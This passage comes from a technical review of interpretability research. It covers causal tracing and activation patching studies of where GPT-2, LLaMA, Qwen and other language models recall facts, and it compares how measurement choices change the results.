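Geva and colleagues had counted only exact matches. Choe and colleagues worried that larger models express the same meaning in other words, so they compared words using Sentence-BERT, a model that converts text into vectors and places similar meanings close together. They counted a token as a match if its similarity to any candidate word was at least 0.7, so "combat" matches "fight" (0.71) but "movie" does not match "cinema" (0.68). They call the share of matching tokens the objects rate.

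Zeroing the early MLPs substantially reduced factual recall in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek descendant, zeroing early attention also reduced recall substantially. Choe and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models store a substantial portion of their facts in early attention.

### Can knockout overrule severing?

Restoration and knockout both point to early attention in Qwen, but severing doesn't. Choe and colleagues favor the knockout result. They argue that information can get around a single blocked attention layer, whereas an MLP works on each token separately, so severing it interrupts the computation directly. In their view, severing therefore doesn't suppress attention enough, while knockout blocks it completely.

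This does not quite describe the interventions correctly, because severing does control the component completely. It holds the component's output at the corrupted value whatever happens around it, and the knockout sets the same kind of output, at the same token, to zero. The two experiments differ in nearly every other way. The severing comparison targeted the most concentrated layer, while the knockout removed five layers at once. Severing takes place in a run with a corrupted subject, and the knockout in a clean run. The severing experiment measures the probability of the right answer, while the objects rate used for the knockout measures how many words related to the subject come out.

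If alternative routes are the problem, the natural fix is to sever five attention layers together and leave the rest of the severing test unchanged. Switching to knockout changes several things at once, so the new result doesn't show which change mattered. Rejecting severing because it disagrees with restoration is also somewhat circular, since the question is how to interpret the restoration result.

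Severing can indeed miss the effect of early attention, but for a different reason. With the name "Michael Jordan", for example, the experimenter restores a clean state at "Jordan", low in the network, while the state at "Michael" stays corrupted. Attention at "Jordan" can then collect little from "Michael" except noise, so freezing it at its corrupted value changes little. If early attention combines the parts of a name, the severing test has already removed the information it would combine. Restoring an attention output avoids this problem by inserting what attention collected from the clean "Michael", and a knockout avoids it by removing that same information from an otherwise normal run.

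All three results then follow if early attention assembles the name and the MLPs retrieve facts about the person. On this reading, Choe and colleagues are right that severing understates the role of early attention, but their conclusion that early attention stores the facts doesn't follow. A model that can't assemble a name will produce few words related to the person, wherever the facts are stored.

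### The precedent in GPT-J

The conflict between restoration and severing first appeared in a GPT-style model, before the Qwen results. In their follow-up on mass editing, Meng and colleagues traced 501 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly and confirmed the model's early attention effect at the last subject token, which the original study had noticed.

Unlike severing the MLPs, severing attention at that token did not shift the curve of effects. They inferred that early attention in GPT-J probably recognises the subject's name and joins its pieces, and that it is not an important mediator when the model recalls facts about the subject.

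Meng and colleagues (2022) and Choe and colleagues (2025) saw the same combination of results but drew opposite conclusions. Meng and colleagues trusted the severing test and treated early attention as preparation for recall, while Choe and colleagues distrusted the test and treated early attention as storage. The test leaves attention little information to collect, so it can't show that collecting is unimportant, which also weakens the 2022 inference. But it does support the narrower conclusion Meng and colleagues drew, that further attention at a token adds little once the state there identifies the subject.

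Choe and colleagues also tested GPT-J, but the only exception they name in the GPT family is GPT-2 Large, where the original study had reported the usual MLP pattern. Because readers of such heat maps can disagree about which models have a notable attention effect, the boundary between families depends partly on judgement.

### Assembling names or storing facts

Choe and colleagues tested whether long names could explain their results. They rewrote CounterFact prompts to obtain 100 facts whose subjects are a single token and for which all the models gave the same predictions, then repeated the restoration test on their four main models. GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B still had their effects in early MLPs, and Qwen2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek descendant still had stronger early attention effects than the GPT-family models. They conclude that Qwen's reliance on early attention is an intrinsic property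 of the model.

This is the best evidence against the idea that early attention only assembles names, because a one-token name needs no assembly, but it isn't conclusive. A token also attends to itself. When a one-token subject opens the prompt, it has nothing else to attend to, and first-layer attention adds a transformed copy of the token's own embedding to its hidden state. Restoring that output in a noisy run restores information about which token it was, which may recover the answer even if the facts are in later MLPs. If early attention only assembles names, its effect should also shrink as names get shorter, but Choe and colleagues compare the models with one another rather than measuring that change.

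In the one-token test, the effect at the token right after the subject increased in all four models. Choe and colleagues suggest that a short name gives the model too few positions to accumulate knowledge, so it continues accumulating it at the next word. The rule that recall happens at the last subject token may therefore depend partly on names having several tokens.

Later work on Qwen locates the important attention more precisely. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed attention heads from three Qwen2.5 models and measured how many of their known facts they could still complete, from a set of 493 facts with one-token answers. Without the heads of layer 0, the very first layer, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 97.2% of its accuracy and Qwen2.5-7B lost 92.8%. The 0.5-billion-parameter model lost only 36.4%, and its most important head was in layer 4. (Venkatesh's text credits these losses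 to a single group of heads in layer 0, while the accompanying table gives them for the whole layer.)

The attention peaks that tracing finds at layers 4 and 5 could reflect the first layer. Choe and colleagues put the peak of Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 4, and their chart shows it at layer 5 in the 3B, 7B and 14B models, which have 36, 28 and 48 layers. They adapted the code of Meng and colleagues, which restores ten layers at a time. If they kept that setting, the first full ten-layer window is centred near layer 4 or 5 and starts at layer 0. If the decisive attention is at the very bottom, the peak should fall at about the same low layer number in models of very different depth, as it does here.

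Venkatesh also gave the models a task that requires no stored facts. In a sentence such as "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", the model has to supply "Mary", which is already in the prompt. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the most important head was again in layer 0. Removing it cut the 7B model's preference for the right name by 89.6% and made the 1.5B model prefer the wrong one. Qwen thus seems to need its first-layer attention to process text at all. That explains why fact completion collapses without it, and it weakens the case that the layer stores facts.

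Similar evidence comes from LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of predicting from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring attention in layer 0 together with the MLPs of layers 1 to 8 at the subject's tokens recovered 0.943 of the effect, about the same as restoring the whole early block (0.936). Restoring either part alone recovered less. Attention therefore seems to supply an input that the MLPs then process, but the first layer's attention is replaceable, since restoring the MLPs of layers 0 to 8 without any attention recovered 0.917.

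### Exceptions and other traces of Qwen

The families are less uniform than the comparison of four main models suggests:

- In GPT-2 Large, early attention made a significant contribution in the restoration test.
- In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoration showed no clear attention effect at the last subject token, but knocking out early attention caused a clear drop in the objects rate.
- In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the knockout results were inconsistent, and Choe and colleagues leave them for future work.

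LLaMA-3.2-3B is the most awkward of these exceptions. Of the three LLaMA models that Choe and colleagues tested, it is the one that behaves like Qwen under knockout, the test they prefer. Under restoration, the three LLaMA models behave alike, but GPT-2 Large becomes an exception. Under severing, there are no exceptions, but the families no longer differ. The distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model falls between the two families, with losses under knockout from both early attention and early MLPs.

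Other groups have since traced Qwen models, and most of them find some early attention effect. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* places it in about layers 1 to 5, at the middle tokens of the subject as well as the last. The effect at the middle tokens is easy to explain if attention is joining the pieces of the name, since part of a name is a poor basis for looking up facts. The paper instead interprets the effect as storage and proposes editing attention along with the MLPs. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo traced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for comparison with a diffusion model and found that early MLPs made the main contribution and early attention a secondary one.

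Early attention may not be special to Qwen at all. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, studied why models that accept images often recall facts worse than the text-only models behind them. As part of this they measured the text-only models, including Qwen2.5-7B and several LLaMA models, with attribution patching. The method estimates the effect of restoring each component from gradients instead of running every restoration separately. For one component at one token, the score is:

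score = |Σ_d g_d (clean_d − corrupted_d)|

Here d runs over the entries of the component's output vector, and g_d is how fast the mismatch with the clean prediction changes as entry d changes. In every text-only model, both early MLPs and early attention scored high across the subject's tokens. So the pattern that Choe and colleagues found in Qwen also appeared in LLaMA, even though their own restoration test had identified only the MLPs there.

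The two measurements differ enough that both could be right. Venhoff and colleagues combined all the tokens of the subject, so attention at the start or middle of a name counts in their scores even if it has little effect at the last token. They also took absolute values, so a component that pushes towards the wrong answer looks as important as one that helps. Their next experiment tested the MLPs directly, in image models built on LLaMA. For questions that the text-only model answered correctly and the image model got wrong, they copied early MLP outputs from the text-only model into the image model. This corrected 35% of the errors on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. They did not run an equivalent test for attention.

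One small comparison suggests that the families differ in depth instead. *The Quantum Sieve Tracer* (2026) reports that a causal trace peaks at layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (relative depth 0.25) and at layer 9 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B (0.56). However, Choe and colleagues found the strongest hidden-state effect in the same Llama model at layer 5 (0.31), close to the relative depth for GPT-2 XL. Because two traces of the same model differ this much, stronger evidence is needed to show a difference between models.

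### The search for an architectural cause

If Qwen does use early attention differently, some feature of its design or training must be responsible. Choe and colleagues compared the obvious candidates. The second column of the table gives the component they identify as the main one in the early layers.

| Model | Main early component | MLP width | Attention heads in all layers | Attention type | Vocabulary |
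|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 6,400 | 1,200 | Standard | 50,257 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MLP | 8,192 | 512 | Grouped | 128,256 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | MLP | 14,336 | 1,024 | Grouped | 128,256 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8,960 | 336 | Grouped | 151,936 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Attention | 13,824 | 1,920 | Grouped | 152,064 |

MLP width does not explain the difference between the Qwen and LLaMA families, because both Qwen values lie between those of the two LLaMA models. The number of attention heads does not explain it either, because one Qwen model has the fewest and the other has the most. Meng and colleagues suggested in 2022 that depth might explain early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, but depth does not fit the results here. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and GPT-2 Medium has 24, and neither shows clear attention effects at the last subject token. Qwen2.5-14B does show them, although it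 has 48 layers, as many as GPT-2 XL.

One argument is that where a model recalls facts depends on its type of attention. An attention head uses queries and keys to select which tokens to read, and values to determine what it takes from them. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so disabling one set affects seven heads.

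Venkatesh argues that this sharing concentrates a model's computation in a few places. In each Qwen model, removing one head was enough to destroy 80% of its accuracy on facts that all three sizes knew, according to the main table of results. In the Pythia models, which use standard attention, the same damage took between 50 and 135 heads. (The text gives eight for the smallest Qwen model. And on facts that each model knew individually, Pythia-6.9B needed only four, so the contrast is less stable than the first comparison suggests.)

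Like Qwen, both LLaMA models in the table have grouped-query attention, yet both rely on early MLPs in the tests by Choe and colleagues. Grouped-query attention alone therefore can't be enough to move the effect into attention. Venkatesh tested no LLaMA model, so the study can't separate the effect of grouped-query attention from the effects of other differences between Qwen and Pythia. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The study also prompted them differently, with plain sentences for Pythia and questions for Qwen.

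Vocabulary size is harder to dismiss than the other candidates. Choe and colleagues reject it because LLaMA's vocabulary is nearly as large as Qwen's, yet its effects resemble GPT's. But the Qwen models have the largest vocabularies in the table, and a threshold between 128,256 and 151,936 tokens would separate them from the rest of the five models, although there is no particular reason to believe in such a threshold. Because only the Qwen family deviates, any feature that all Qwen models share and the others lack fits the data perfectly, including Alibaba's choice of training text.

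In the restoration test, each distilled DeepSeek model resembled the model it started from. The Qwen-based models had early attention effects, and the LLaMA-based model had no clear ones. DeepSeek's further training on R1's text didn't erase this difference, so it probably comes from the original models' design or training. Choe and colleagues suspect an interaction between design choices, training objectives and the course of optimisation. Separating these would require training pairs of models that differ in a single feature, as Venkatesh proposes for grouped-query attention.

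## The case that the location depends on the measurement

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Choe and colleagues' restoration test pointed to early attention, but their severing test didn't. Both tests used the same weights, so the disagreement can't come from Qwen's design or training. Since two tests can disagree about where one model recalls facts, different results from two models don't prove that the models differ. Matching results are also weaker evidence that two models are alike, because the researchers may have made the same measurement choices.

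Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much these choices matter. Activation patching means copying internal states from one run into another, and causal tracing is one version of it. Zhang and Nanda traced facts again in GPT-2 XL, with some checks in GPT-2 Large and GPT-J, while varying the corruption, the readout (the number that scores the model's output) and the number of layers restored together.

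### Noise or a swapped subject

A swap only works if the two prompts have the same number of tokens, because every state in one run needs a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda put together 145 such pairs from Meng and colleagues' prompts. In GPT-2 XL, they restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, close to where the 2022 study had found it, but the peak barely stood out with a swapped subject. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap.

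This may be partly because noise does more than remove information about the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 Small with the name-completion task that Venkatesh later gave to Qwen, which uses sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output, and on clean prompts they put 0.58 of their attention on it. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", these heads attended mostly to "John", the right answer for the new sentence. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that influence these heads fully recovered the answer after a swap, but only about half recovered it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and the task doesn't require stored facts.

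A swap also measures only the information that differs between the two subjects, such as Jordan and Pelé. The curve may therefore be flatter because the swap measures less, rather than because the MLPs are inactive.

Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results with noise are illusory. But noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. When they traced addition and subtraction in GPT-J, the swap concentrated the effect more, by a factor of up to four, so results from one kind of corruption can't be converted to the other by a fixed factor.

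The result also depends on which words the experimenter corrupts. In the task with John and Mary, corrupting the second "John" missed at least two of the three heads that copy the name, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" found all three with most combinations of corruption method and readout. Studies of factual recall usually corrupt only the subject. A component that processes only "is located in" then computes the same output in both runs, so restoring it changes nothing, however much the model depends on it.

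### Probability or logit

Before a language model assigns probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The probability of a token is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), most effects of patching add up in logits, while probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and suppresses them elsewhere. The same increase in the right answer's logit raises its probability a lot when that logit is close to the highest, and very little when it is far below.

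This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the right answer has only one competitor, and d is the right answer's logit minus the competitor's. The probability of the right answer is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose also that corruption leaves d at −1 for one fact and at −6 for another. Restoring component A raises d by 2 for the first fact only, and restoring component B raises d by 4 for the second only.

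| | Fact 1: d | Fact 1: p | Fact 2: d | Fact 2: p | Average gain in d | Average gain in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | −1 | 0.269 | −6 | 0.002 | – | – |
| A restored | 1 | 0.731 | −6 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.231 |
| B restored | −1 | 0.269 | −2 | 0.119 | 2 | 0.058 |

B matters twice as much as A when measured by logit difference, but A matters about four times as much as B when measured by probability. Both rankings are correct. A changes the model's answer on the first fact to the right one, while B shifts the logit difference on the second fact by a large amount without changing which answer the model ranks first.

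In GPT-2 XL, the readout affects even the claim about token position. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of the MLPs over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. After a swap, the ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 and 0.77. With noise and the logit difference, the MLPs therefore had a larger total effect at the middle subject tokens than at the last one, where Meng and colleagues located recall in the same model.

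The ratio of 0.77 suggests that maps of probability overstate how much the last subject token stands out. It doesn't show that the model recalls facts in the middle of a name, because these totals include the first layers, and the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output on any task.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, as does *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). A component that raises the scores of all city names raises "Paris" and "Rome" alike, so its effect cancels out of the difference. It would still affect the logit of "Paris" alone. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) uses the logit of the correct answer alone. Fierro and colleagues also tried probability. In EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, this made attention at the last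 subject token look more important than the MLPs at the last prompt token. They considered this an overestimate and based their main conclusions on logits.

Another weakness of probability is that it can't fall below zero. In the task with John and Mary, a swap reduced the average probability of the right name to 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than another 0.03 on average. With swaps, Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two heads known to work against the right name. Noise left the probability at 0.13, which was high enough for them to detect both.

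### One layer or a window of layers

Restoring one MLP at a time has little effect, which is why Meng and colleagues restored ten at once. If the layers contributed independently, a window's effect would equal the sum of the effects of its layers. Zhang and Nanda compared the window effects with these sums in GPT-2 XL, adding noise and measuring probability as in the 2022 study. The window's peak was 1.40 times as high as the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer effects had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

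They suggest that the excess arises because restoring several layers at once stops corrupted information from re-entering between them, and because some layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone. The shape of the probability curve probably adds to the excess, since two moderate effects can together raise an answer past the threshold. It can't explain all of the excess, because the windows typically exceeded the sums by at least 20% across readouts and types of corruption.

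A fixed window also blurs the results more in models with fewer layers. Ten layers are 21% of GPT-2 XL but 36% of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28. Fierro and colleagues avoided this by restoring about 12% of each model's layers, or five in EuroLLM, four in the multilingual model XGLM and three in mT5. These windows are much narrower than those of Meng and colleagues, so restoring fewer layers could partly explain a weak peak in Fierro and colleagues' maps.

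### Restoring, removing and replacing

Restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient for the answer, and removing it tests whether it is necessary, so the two tests can give opposite results. If either of two components can supply the answer alone, restoring one recovers the answer, but removing one has no effect because the other still works. If the answer needs both components, removing one destroys the answer but restoring one does not recover it, so an experimenter who only restores states would miss them.

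Removing a component also means putting something in its place. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) lists four options: zeros, the component's average output, random noise, or its output on some other prompt. Zeros are the simplest, but most networks are never trained with components zeroed out. Suppose one entry of an MLP's output is always between 4.8 and 5.2. It carries almost no information about which fact the prompt requires, yet setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any they have processed before. Setting it to the average, 5, removes the same information but keeps the input close to what those layers normally receive.

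The average can still be a state that no real prompt produces. *The Hydra Effect* says that outputs from other prompts are probably the most principled choice, because those states occur naturally. A newer option, from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), is to use the constant that harms the model's predictions least. The paper applies this to causal tracing, removing the subject with this constant instead of Gaussian noise.

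Geva and colleagues and Choe and colleagues both did their knockouts by setting values to zero. This can disrupt the model in general, so a fall in the attributes rate or the objects rate may reflect that disruption as well as the loss of facts. The risk is greatest in the lowest layers, because every later computation depends on them, and those are the layers in dispute in Qwen.

### Components that act together or compensate

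Most tracing studies test components one at a time, or in blocks of neighbouring layers. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured how far pairs of components depart from simple addition:

interaction(i, j) = effect(i and j together) − effect(i) − effect(j)

In one experiment, researchers inserted states from an altered prompt into an otherwise normal run of GPT-2 Small, first in one component and then in two. For some pairs of attention heads and MLP layers, the effect of changing both was well above the sum of their separate effects, and for others it was below that sum, so a ranking of single components can't predict the effect of changing two together.

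Yan and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing a set of components. One takes the components with the largest individual effects. The other searches for a set with a large joint effect, for example by adding one component at a time and retesting the whole set. On a test of gender bias in GPT-2 Medium, with 40% of the attention heads selected, choosing heads by individual effect scored 0.205 and adding them one at a time scored 0.237. A faster search based on gradients, which Yan and colleagues also designed, scored 0.233.

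The choice of method also affected where the selected components were. In another test of gender bias in GPT-2 Medium, this time on MLP neurons, the gradient search selected more neurons from the first layer, while the simple ranking selected more from later layers. It is less clear whether this happens with facts. Yan and colleagues report that their search also beat the simple ranking on CounterFact, in GPT-2 Small and a smaller distilled version. But some of those scores are in the thousands, while the metric they define for facts is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. Until someone explains the mismatch, the CounterFact scores are poor evidence of how large the joint effects are.

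A separate problem is that the rest of the network can compensate when an experimenter removes a part. *The Hydra Effect* reports that, in factual recall, when one attention layer is removed, another makes up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect on ordinary training text when they removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes it overshot the head's original effect.

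One cause of the repair is that a transformer rescales its final hidden state to a standard size before computing its output. If removing a head makes that state smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything else in it, including other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda also found that small groups of neurons cause part of the repair. These neurons normally cancel some of what a head adds, and they cancel less when the head is removed.

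A removal test therefore measures the damage left after other components compensate, which can be much smaller than the removed component's normal contribution. Removing the backup as well would reveal more, but the experimenter has to know which component is the backup. The interactions that Yan and colleagues measured don't identify backups on their own. Removing two components that cover for each other would do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, but removing two unrelated components can do the same if the metric is nonlinear, as probability is.

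### Keeping only correct answers

Researchers usually trace only facts that the model completes correctly, because tracing measures how far the correct answer can be recovered. But a model can give the right answer without having stored the fact, for example by guessing a nationality from a name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) examined 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues had collected because GPT-2 XL completes them correctly. It classed 510 as likely products of such shortcuts and about 478 as likely recall of the specific fact, though it couldn't tell which of them were lucky guesses. Only about 40% of the collection is therefore suitable for studying recall. If shortcuts depend on different tokens or layers than recall does, an average over the whole collection mixes the locations of two processes.

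The filter also selects different facts for different models. Park and Jo, in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, started from the same 1,209 facts and kept those that each model got right. Llama-3-8B gave the correct answers in its set an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B. To test whether this confidence matters, they split each model's facts into thirds by the probability of the correct answer. The peak of the early site was higher in the top third than in the bottom third, at 85.9% against 72.6% of the lost probability in Llama and 77.0% against 72.0% in Qwen, but its location was the same in every third. Differences in confidence therefore weaken comparisons of peak height much more than comparisons of location.

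### Which studies can be compared

| Study | Corruption | Readout | Layers per window | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | Noise, ten samples | Raw probability | 10 | 1,000 |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Swapped subject | Normalised probability | 10 | 400 |
| Choe and colleagues | Noise | Raw probability | 5 in the knockout | 100 per model |
| Fierro and colleagues | Noise, ten samples | Logit | 12% of depth | 213 to 2,332 per model and language |
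| Park and Jo | Noise | Normalised probability | 10 | Correct ones out of 1,209 |

The safest comparisons are between models in the same row. Sen Sharma and colleagues traced Mamba and Pythia with the same corruption and readout, so comparing those two is more reliable than comparing their Mamba results with the 2022 results for GPT-2 XL. Fierro and colleagues retraced GPT-2 XL with their own settings, which gives their multilingual models a proper baseline. In Choe and colleagues' results, the positions of the peaks can be compared across model families, but the heights are hard to interpret because they use raw probabilities.

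In the rows for Choe and colleagues and for Park and Jo, the rough positions of the peaks can be compared, with some allowance for the different facts and model sizes, but the heights can't. Both studies traced Qwen2.5 models by adding noise and measuring probability, but only one normalised the effects. On a single fact, normalising can't change which component ranks higher, because it divides both effects by the same total. It does change the average over facts, because it gives each fact equal weight. In a raw average, a fact with a total effect of 0.5 can count ten times as much as one with a total effect of 0.05.

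The strength of the early site in Sen Sharma and colleagues' results can't be compared with its strength in the other rows, because the choice between noise and a swap by itself changed the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL by a factor of two to five. The logit effects that Fierro and colleagues report are on a different scale from the effects in all the other rows.

### Results that survive a change of method

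In several cases the early site still appears when the protocol changes, so measurement can't explain everything. Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped subjects, the kind of corruption that flattened the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL, and still found a strong MLP effect at the last subject token of Pythia-2.8b. Geva and colleagues identified the early MLPs in GPT-2 XL by knockout, which doesn't involve corrupting the prompt or restoring the correct answer.

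Park and Jo made the most direct check, in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, the latter initialized from the weights of Qwen2.5. Besides causal tracing, they zeroed the MLP outputs at the last subject token, ten layers at a time, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. They also scored each MLP by multiplying its output by the gradient of that log-probability. Attribution patching is similar, but it multiplies the gradient by the difference between the MLP's outputs in a clean and a corrupted run. Park and Jo's score needs neither a corrupted run nor a replacement value.

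Park and Jo then checked whether the methods ranked the layers in the same order, where a correlation of 1 means identical rankings. Gradients and tracing correlated at 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. Knockout and tracing correlated at 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. The gradient scores were also highest at the last subject token.

The three methods share some choices that make agreement somewhat easier to reach. Park and Jo aggregated the gradient scores over the same ten-layer windows, and neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, which smooths all three curves. All three methods also score the output by probability or its logarithm, so the check doesn't cover the logit difference, the readout that gave the last subject token a weaker effect in GPT-2 XL. Still, tracing adds noise, knockout inserts zeros and the gradient method does neither, so an artefact of any one intervention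 is unlikely to explain a peak that appears in all three.

For token position and layer depth, the measurement explanation accounts for much of the variation in how strong and sharp the peaks are, but less of the variation in where they are. It is more convincing for the type of component. Park and Jo compared their three methods only on MLPs, so the agreement between them doesn't show how much attention contributes. In Qwen, where attention's contribution is at issue, the methods still disagree.

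## Larger dense models and mixture-of-experts models

The positions of the peaks change less than their heights when the method changes, so positions are safer to compare across models of different sizes. Most of the models traced so far are small, and evidence quickly becomes scarce above 20 billion parameters.

Larger models aren't always deeper. Qwen2.5-14B has more than nine times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but no more layers, and GPT-J, also larger than GPT-2 XL, has fewer. Much of the growth since GPT-2 has come from wider layers, so a site could stay at the same depth in a much larger model because that model has no more layers.

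### From GPT-2 to 70 billion parameters

Meng and colleagues reused the GPT-2 XL prompts for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, dropping those that the larger model would have completed with a different word. The evidence for the two sites in all three models therefore comes from mostly the same facts.

In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three at 20 billion parameters, the attention components with strong effects were lower in the network than in the smaller models. Restoring a hidden state before the last subject token also made the right answer less likely, whereas it had little effect in the smaller models. This may be because a partly restored name points the model to someone else. For example, a clean "Michael" with a garbled surname could suggest a different Michael. Nobody has tested this explanation.

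Outside the GPT family, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports the whole pattern in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where MLPs matter most early and attention matters most late. Qwen's early attention effect doesn't depend on size, since Choe and colleagues found it in models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The exceptions in other families don't suggest a trend with size either, because GPT-2 Large and LLaMA-3.2-3B both have smaller and larger relatives that show the usual pattern.

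*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) traced the largest models in any of these studies, though its aim was to test whether a model keeps the same fact in the same place when the prompt is in another language. It traced capital cities in Gemma-2-27B, Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B. Llama-3.1-70B is the largest of the dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Mixtral-8x22B, a mixture-of-experts model, has about 141 billion parameters but uses only about 39 billion for each token.

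| Model | Parameters (billions) | Traced by | Early components in restoration tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, four sizes | 0.12 to 1.5 | Meng and colleagues, Choe and colleagues | MLPs, plus attention in GPT-2 Large |
| LLaMA-3.1 and 3.2 | 1 to 8 | Choe and colleagues | MLPs |
| Qwen2.5, five sizes | 0.5 to 14 | Choe and colleagues | MLPs and attention |
| GPT-J | 6 | Meng and colleagues, Choe and colleagues | MLPs, plus attention in the first layers |
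| GPT-NeoX | 20 | Meng and colleagues | MLPs, plus attention in the first layers |
| Gemma-2, Aya-23 | 27, 35 | Schut and colleagues | Not separated |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | Schut and colleagues | Not separated |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 141 | Schut and colleagues | Not separated |

In all four models, Schut and colleagues found one group of effects at the subject's tokens in the middle layers and another in later layers. This agrees with the two sites, but the evidence is limited. They restored only whole hidden states, so the traces can't show whether MLPs or attention produced the effects. As with Mamba, some of this pattern would appear in any left-to-right model. Many country names are only one or two tokens long, so they barely test whether a name's last token is special.

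Their prompts also put most of the relation first, as in "The capital of Canada is". By the time a model reaches "Canada", it has already read "capital", so it could retrieve "Ottawa" there. It can't do this at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in", because the relation comes after the subject. An effect at the subject in Llama-3.1-70B may therefore come from a state that already contains the specific answer, not just general information about the country. Schut and colleagues instead suggest that the model identifies the country at the first site and recalls the capital at the later one.

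The result for token position depends on which words the experimenter corrupts, in larger models as well as in GPT-2 XL. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) traces GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2 with noise on the relation instead of the subject. MLPs and attention both had by far their largest effects at the last prompt token. A subject that comes before the relation can't show any effect in this test, because the noise comes after it. The strong effect of MLPs at the last token is more surprising, because when the subject is corrupted, the effect there is attributed mainly to attention.

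### Comparing depths

If the MLP peak stayed at GPT-2 XL's relative depth of 0.35, it would be at about layer 10 in GPT-J (0.35 × 28) and about layer 15 or 16 in GPT-NeoX (0.35 × 44). Meng and colleagues later chose lower layers than these for editing facts in the two models.

| Model | Layers | Layers where MLPs matter most | Relative depth | How researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 17 | 0.35 | Peak effect of restored MLPs |
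| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 15 | 0.31 | Highest concentration of the MLP effect |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | 3 | 0.19 | Highest concentration of the MLP effect |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 4 | 0.14 | Highest concentration of the MLP effect |
| GPT-J | 28 | 3 to 8 | 0.11 to 0.29 | Largest change when severing MLPs |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 | 6 to 10 | 0.14 to 0.23 | Range for editing |

GPT-2 XL, the model behind the original finding, has the highest site in the table. In the other models, the site is generally closer to a fifth of the way up than a third. Size doesn't explain the difference. LLaMA-3.2-1B is smaller than GPT-2 XL and GPT-NeoX is 13 times larger, but those two models have sites at similar relative depths.

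The rows come from different tests, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The three rows with the highest concentration are the fairest comparison because Choe and colleagues chose those layers by the same rule. They also show a clear gap between GPT-2 XL and the two newer models. But in the same study, the hidden-state peak in LLaMA-3.2-1B is at 0.31, as in GPT-2 XL. So whether the site has moved depends partly on whether one measures hidden states or MLPs.

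Within a model family, the evidence on depth is mixed. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were built by the same group of developers and trained on the same dataset. The middle of the chosen range is layer 5.5 in GPT-J and layer 8 in GPT-NeoX, at relative depths of 0.20 and 0.18, so the site seems to move to later layers as the network gets deeper. But in the three largest Qwen2.5 models, the early attention peak stays at layer 5, so its relative depth falls from 0.18 to 0.10 as the number of layers grows. Both results would fit if joining the pieces of a name takes a fixed number of layers, while retrieving facts spreads out over the layers available.

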